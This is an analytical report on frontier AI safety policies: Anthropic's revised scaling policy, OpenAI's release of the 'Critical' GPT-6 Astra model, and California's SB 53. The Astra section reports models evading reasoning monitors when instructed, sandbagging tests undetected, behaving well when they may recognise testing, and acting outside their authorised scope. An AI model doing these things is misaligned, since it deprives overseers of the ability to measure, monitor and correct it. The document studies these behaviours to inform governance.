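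OpenAI's clause is the easiest to hold a company to, because it requires an announcement that outsiders can examine. It also sets a minimum level of protection, though a low one, since OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still be more protective than a competitor that had almost none. Anthropic's new approach requires no such announcement. Its strict promise applies only when rivals are behind or behave well, so the company no longer has to relax it when a rival behaves badly.

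### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will push its departments to work together on them. It calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress.

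In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two of the goals by launching its planned "moonshot" research projects on security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither achievement shows that the company's models had become safer, but Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

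The Risk Reports are a more substantial addition. Each must cover all the models Anthropic offers to the public and present the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk and describe any significant departure from the safeguards in its previous report. The EU code lets a signatory give its reasons for a release to the AI Office alone, so Anthropic has promised the public more on this point than the code requires.

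The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The EU code sets no comparable deadline for internal models. However, the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge its conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost all of the report. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and lets them criticise anything that isn't confidential. But they receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have approved it, so the review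 may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it is working towards earlier reviews.

The trigger for this review depends heavily on how Anthropic defines a highly capable model. In February it meant one that could compress two years of AI progress at 2018–2024 rates into a single year. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and two years' progress in one would mean growth of

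*9 × 9 = 81*

times. Under the July version, a model also counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. But the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed. AI could therefore do a great deal of Anthropic's research before the company had to bring in a reviewer.

Later versions of the policy changed the rules for reviewing and sharing Risk Reports. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, has been able to demand a review of any report and veto the choice of reviewers. In July Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction, which the EU code doesn't require for public summaries. It also began requiring that the full report go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, citing the need to protect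 highly sensitive information as the company grew.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

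In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. Thresholds proved harder to apply than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results made a weak case, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

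Anthropic also argues that no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. Its example is SL5, a security standard from the research organisation RAND for stopping the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers impossible to meet at present. However, the security that Anthropic moved into its recommendations for the industry is roughly SL4, one level lower. Although Anthropic had warned in 2025 that its highest threshold might require more than SL4, the impossibility of SL5 doesn't explain why the company stopped promising SL4.

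Williams and Freund largely accept the argument about competition. They see three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the third because the second would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require expensive safeguards or a pause.

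But they also describe a real loss, because a pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious and might have moved others to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not have the same effect. They suggest firmer promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability, and competition doesn't explain why it made neither.

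In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The footnote about competitors gives Anthropic a partial defence. But the 2025 policy opened its executive summary with the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the exception in a footnote to the rule on policy changes. Most readers could reasonably have taken the promise as firm, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

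### Who could have stopped the change

Anthropic's board of directors could have stopped the 2026 rewrite. Under the company's 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust, which elects some of the directors, could object to changes but not veto them. Under the new policy, if a Risk Report defends going ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve it, which gives the Trust a veto in those cases.

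No regulator had to approve the rewrite, because no law required the promise to pause. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could drop a voluntary promise without changing those duties. The EU code still obliges it to act on any risk that is unacceptable by its own criteria. If Anthropic released a model in the EU after calling its risk high in a Risk Report, the AI Office would have good grounds to ask how the release complied with the code. A similar question arises under the Seoul commitments, but no one enforces them.

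The public learned of the new policy on the day it took effect. In 2025 Anthropic had promised to update the public version before any change took effect, but the new policy also allows it to publish on the same day. If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the board and the Trust knew beforehand. Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's public change log mentions a public consultation or advance notice to any government.

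### Did competition weaken the thresholds?

A developer bears the burden of its own safety threshold, but much of the benefit depends on what its rivals do. If competition weakens such thresholds, a company would be expected to loosen burdensome promises as they come close to applying and keep those it has already implemented. Anthropic's record mostly fits this pattern. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had activated in May 2025, and gave up promises about more demanding ones. Its policy also gave rivals' conduct more weight over time. In 2023 a rival's conduct could justify looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From 2024 it could do so whenever a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and in 2026 rivals' conduct became a basic condition of the promise to delay.

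Anthropic loosened several commitments close to when they would have applied. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. In May, as it activated them, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against employees with access to the systems that process its models' weights. In early February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It removed the threshold later that month.

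Anthropic might have made some of these changes even without competitors, as it learned how hard the original rules were to apply. Crossing the threshold for an entry-level researcher would have required ASL-3 security and a written argument that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable, but not necessarily a pause. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Anthropic excluded employees with special access partly because it thought there were too few of them to affect the risk much. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

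Anthropic did not give competition as the main reason for a change until 2026. This is strong evidence that competition limits what a developer will promise about costly future safeguards, but not that it makes a developer remove existing ones. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

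### The judgements on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic applied the revised policy in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 is the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as COVID-19.

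The finding on CB-1 is fairly easy to accept, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is. CB-1 calls for ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, and outside researchers can also test these filters by trying to get past them on the released model.

CB-2 is much harder to check. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its definition from a model that significantly helps expert-backed teams to one that can replace scarce human expertise. To meet the current definition, a model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes to design and deploy a new weapon. Without the model, the team would have needed one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new wording requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon, since the old one referred to harm far beyond that of COVID-19.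 It is therefore hard to tell which version's threshold a given model would cross first.

An outsider also cannot run the decisive experiment, which would mean giving such a team a model without safeguards and asking them to make a weapon. Tests on the public version mostly measure the filters, and results from harmless substitute tasks are open to dispute. Still, Anthropic now has less reason to deny that a model has reached CB-2 than it had under the old policy, when the corresponding threshold was expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. If a model crosses CB-2 today, Anthropic mainly has to extend its existing protections to more uses and identify the most worrying routes to a weapon for policymakers.

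The card also rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a less favourable rating, but the policy gives no probability for either term and requires no particular response when the rating changes. Readers can examine the reasons given in the card and look for signs of misalignment in the public model, but they can't check how the model behaves inside Anthropic or how well the company monitors it there. In the policy, Anthropic says it expects the greatest near-term danger of sabotage to be inside the company.

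The rule on outside review applies to Risk Reports, not system cards. Anthropic's next Risk Report must cover Opus 5.5 if the company still offers the model, and the Trust could demand a review of the report even if Anthropic decided that the model was not highly capable.

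## OpenAI's release of a model above its own highest threshold

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if the company judges its safeguards good enough, so the release did not in itself break the framework. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI met the framework's other conditions, because the company wrote them, interpreted them and ran most of the tests.

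### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

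- with the help of tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, and write working attacks on them without human intervention;
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

A High model would mostly make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, whereas a Critical one could produce attacks without precedent.

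Before OpenAI offers a High model to customers, it must have safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or monitoring or vetting users. Before large-scale use inside the company, it must also have safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI promised to halt development at that level, and in April 2025 it had not yet specified which safeguards and security would allow development to resume. It expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

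The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high" and said it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, only in February 2026, and that release drew a complaint under California's SB 53.

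The definition that OpenAI applied to Astra differs from the 2025 text only in its first condition, which now refers to "the model" instead of a "tool-augmented model". This makes little difference, because OpenAI gave Astra tools in its tests and describes what the model can do with them. OpenAI may have changed other parts of the framework, because the April 2025 version has 21 numbered pages and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) describes a document of 29 pages.

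### Who decides

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff first reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

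Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not have to tell a regulator or the public if its leadership overrules the group. The leadership received the group's recommendation on Astra and then determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

### From August to the release

The April 2025 framework and OpenAI's announcements give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
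|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Additional safeguards during development if it forecast that a model would become Critical | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | The same | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it would revise the framework |
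| 28 August | The same | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | A halt in development until it had specified Critical standards, and sufficient safeguards during development | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Sufficient safeguards for release, and a public account of its tests and reasons | Began the release and published the system card |

The main doubt is whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. That fits the framework if "cannot rule out" was a warning rather than a finding. But OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before it declared the model Critical, and it did not announce another halt on 1 September.

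OpenAI can reply that it restarted the run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and that these were the Critical standard it had promised to specify. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) requires the safeguards to prevent malicious users from using Astra to attack hardened critical systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. It does not set a measurable level for either requirement.

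Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past the model's own training, though other safeguards, such as software that detects dangerous requests, might still have stopped it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI sets a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. It did not disclose the required refusal rate in the announcement, so readers cannot tell from it whether Astra met the requirement.

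OpenAI also restricted what most customers could do with the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The framework accepts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard.

### How strong the evidence for Critical was

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol on this test, and also discovered two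 previously unknown flaws.

The most relevant evidence comes from two longer trials in which experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. In the first, Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

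Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks worked on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was still only High, since the framework requires a Critical model to succeed against "many" hardened critical systems and doesn't define "many". To its credit, OpenAI chose the rating that brought more restrictions. But a company keener to release a model could have used the same wording to justify the lower rating.

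### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI describes counting refusals as successes, one of Martino Lena's examples of a value judgement, only for its biological and chemical tests, so the practice does not seem to have affected the Critical rating for cybersecurity. In four tests for the High level in biology, it had these effects:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals counted as successes |
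|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The choice changes the result of only one test, on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. That test has 60 questions, so the two scores are equivalent to 38 and 54 correct answers, and the difference is 16 questions that Astra refused or deliberately did not answer in full. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that also tested Astra, excludes refusals from its own scores. By that method Astra's score would be

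*38 ÷ (60 − 16) ≈ 86%*

which is also above the threshold. OpenAI's method is therefore cautious but not unreasonable. The choice also had little practical effect, since OpenAI already had High safeguards for biology in place.

Its main drawback is that a model can score higher by refusing more often. OpenAI attributes most of the very large increases in some of Astra's scores to its safety training rather than to greater ability. The 2025 framework describes the more direct method of testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI used such a version of Astra in most of its tests for the Critical level in biology.

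The thresholds for those Critical tests probably matter more than the treatment of refusals. OpenAI had decided to replace two of its three existing tests with three new ones, and it set provisional thresholds for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of the thresholds in all four tests that OpenAI now uses. In one, it had to predict how changes to a human protein affect the protein's function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI admits that such thresholds are difficult to set. It published both figures, so readers can see how far Astra fell short, but they have little basis for judging whether 0.60 is the right threshold.

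### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses other AI models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In the system card, OpenAI reports that this monitoring has become less reliable. Astra tends to write less than Sol and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need, though much of the difference disappears when Astra reasons at greater length. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, but monitors that could also see its actions were generally much harder to evade. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra has capabilities that could enable it to evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

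OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the model anyway. The worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and other tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In one of these, a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Astra never tried to attack the systems around its assigned task, while Sol did in 56% of tests. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's figure as 48% for what appears to be the same evaluation. Both figures favour Astra, but the difference shows how much readers depend on OpenAI to explain its measurements.

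The second reason is weaker than it looks because a model may behave well if it recognises that it is being tested. Monitoring its reasoning is one way to detect this, so when that reasoning becomes harder to monitor, good test results also become harder to trust. OpenAI acknowledged some of this when it revised the system card on 9 September, six days after the release. It added that an absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

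Weaker monitoring can also affect how models are rated against the thresholds. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, at least when told to. A future model that did this unprompted could appear to be below a threshold it had crossed. This possibility makes Astra's lower ratings in biology and AI research somewhat less certain, though deliberate underperformance would not explain its Critical rating in cybersecurity, where it did well. The framework's proposed solution is to find a test method that overcomes deliberate underperformance or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

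The framework sets no threshold for monitorability, but it suggests that the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards should hold even if the model is able to undermine them. OpenAI treats monitoring as a second layer of protection. It sets out its full case in an internal Safeguards Report and publishes a summary.

OpenAI has also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It said it would share more about its approach in the coming months. Without a published limit, outsiders could not tell whether the next model had crossed it.

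Competition could make this promise harder to keep. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, because others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

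### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had cited Astra's success in staying within its scope as evidence that Astra was safe to release.

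The decision suggests that poor results in OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release. But the reported reason was the model's behaviour, whereas the framework's thresholds are based on capability. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI publishes its findings for major deployments, so it does not have to issue a system card for a model it never releases. The public therefore has little chance of comparing the results that stopped GPT-6.1 with those that OpenAI considered good enough for Astra.

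### How far the threshold constrained OpenAI

OpenAI imposed burdensome restrictions on itself without an order from any regulator. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and its strictest security for all work involving the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. On 18 August, a significant number of projects were still on hold because they did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI had also told the public about the possible danger within a day of reaching its conclusion, almost four weeks before the release.

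The threshold explains only some of OpenAI's caution. OpenAI began the two-week training pause in response to the Hugging Face breach, before it had concluded that Astra might be Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The breach and the conclusion about Astra came within a few weeks of each other, so it is difficult to know how strict OpenAI would have been if a model had crossed the threshold without a recent breach.

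OpenAI chose the stricter interpretation when it rated Astra's cyber capabilities and when it counted refusals. But the decisions that could have blocked the release were whether the safeguards were sufficient and how much loss of monitoring to accept. OpenAI decided both in favour of release, after several weeks of delay, and its published standards are least specific for these two decisions. This does not show that it decided wrongly, but under its own framework nobody outside the company could have required a different decision.

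The EU's AI Office can better examine those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that refers to frontier safety laws, defines systemic risk to include foreseeable severe harm from developing a model as well as from deploying it. If OpenAI has placed Astra on the EU market, it must give the Office a Model Report. Officials could then ask what refusal rate OpenAI had required and what further decline in monitoring would lead it to withhold a model.

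## California's law on published safety frameworks

Under its own framework, OpenAI was accountable to nobody outside the company for releasing Astra. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's Attorney General can sue them if they don't. Developers still decide most of what they commit to in their frameworks.

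### Why California chose disclosure

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to work out a policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group's report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, appeared in June 2025, and Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, that September. The new law codifies parts of the report, which recommended stronger disclosure duties, according to a law firm's guide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

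The case for disclosure is that the state sees only part of developers' research on the dangers of their own models. A legislature that set a limit on what models may do would therefore have to guess where the danger begins. Disclosure and incident reports would give it better evidence, which could support firmer limits later. The experts also drew on older industries such as tobacco, where companies knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public.

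The Legislature adopted much of this reasoning in the act's opening findings. It added that developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public.

This is a good argument for asking for information first, but someone has to be able to check the information. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted independent ways to verify safety claims, and SB 53 provides few. A developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the act doesn't require it to hire any.

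### Which developers and which harms

The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must have a framework.

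Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law without facing a fine under the act.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

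- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These numbers are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which start at thousands of deaths. But the definition is narrow in other ways. If a criminal gang directed a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the definition however many people died, because humans were supervising the model. A thousand separate $2 million frauds would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The definition also leaves out harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the EU code must treat as a systemic risk.

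### What the developer decides and what the law adds

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company. The act divides the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it | What the act requires |
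|---|---|---|
| Which harms count as catastrophic | The Legislature | The developer must manage risks of these harms |
| When a model is capable enough to be dangerous | The developer | It must describe its thresholds and how it assesses them |
| Which safeguards to apply | The developer | It must describe its approach and follow it |
| Whether to release the model | The developer | It must review its safeguards as its framework describes |
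| Whether the developer broke its framework | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A civil penalty |

In the earlier invented example, developer B's model scored 62 on a test of help with cyberattacks, against a limit of 80. The EU's AI Office could argue that a limit of 80 is too high. California's Attorney General could not argue this under SB 53 as long as B has described the limit and how it assesses it. But if B's next model scored 85 and B released it without the safeguards that its framework required above 80, B would be breaking the law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would only have been breaking a promise.

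The act also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. The prohibition does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report covers practical matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

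The deadline is a clear improvement on the EU code, which sets none for its public summaries. If Google released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro today and published the model card weeks later, it would break California law, provided it had trained the model with enough computing power for the law to apply. Calling the release a preview probably wouldn't exempt Google, because under the act a developer deploys a model when it lets third parties use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

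Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This rule is less helpful for risk assessments, because developers only have to publish summaries of them. A company can leave information out of a very short summary without redacting anything, so readers may never learn what was omitted.

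A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. xAI could no longer drop its thresholds without explanation, as it did in 2025. But a developer could loosen a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. The act doesn't specify which version binds the developer in the meantime. A court might well choose the older one, because it was the only version the public could read.

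### What only the state receives

Frontier developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

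- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

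Only the last of these can alert the state before anyone is harmed, and the developer must first detect the deception and judge the risk to be materially higher.

Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the Office. This requirement partly fills the gap that the EU code leaves for models that a developer never markets.

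The act exempts incident reports, the summaries on internal use and employees' reports from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them. From 1 January 2027, the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Readers might learn how many incidents there were, but not which companies were involved. The Office and the Attorney General may pass individual incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

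The Office must review the incident reports, but the act gives it no express power to question a developer, demand the full assessment behind a summary or delay a release. The Office is a weak forum in Bovens's sense because it receives a developer's account but depends on the Attorney General to act on it.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The Attorney General may also learn of a breach from an employee. Developers may not punish or silence employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would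 have taken the same action anyway.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with directors every quarter. These rules are far more detailed than anything in the EU code, but the law's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on another product has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protections don't cover talking to journalists.

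The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is

*1,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000,000 = 0.005%*

of its revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3%. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the act doesn't explain how to count them. A developer that ignored its framework for 90 days might have committed one violation or 90.

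New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law drops this ban and relies on published frameworks, as California's does. It differs mainly in supervision. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Each repeat violation can bring a fine of up to $3 million. A dedicated office is probably better placed to question developers than California's disaster agency, though the fines are still small for the largest companies.

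### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that its own safety framework required.

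The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The safeguards column of that row lists several requirements for models that are High in cybersecurity. One of them, which applies to "large-scale internal deployment", reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", and the column adds no further condition. Such safeguards protect against the model itself, for instance if it deceives staff or sabotages research.

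The neighbouring column, which describes the risks, mentions models that could get past OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and would clarify this in future versions.

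The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, since people usually look for required safeguards in the column that lists them. The other requirements in the same cell, on security and misuse, apply whether or not the model is autonomous. In April 2025, long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also read the clause to mean that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode was one of the bill's sponsors, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

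OpenAI's reading has some support too. The only danger in that row that comes from the model itself involves long-range autonomy. A second table in the framework proposes a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy has High capability in any area. This would be largely redundant for cybersecurity if High capability alone required the safeguards.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that substitute tests had found no such ability and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The card's other results are mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated cyberattacks, and US government testers found the model still making progress after tens of hours. But it solved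 none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

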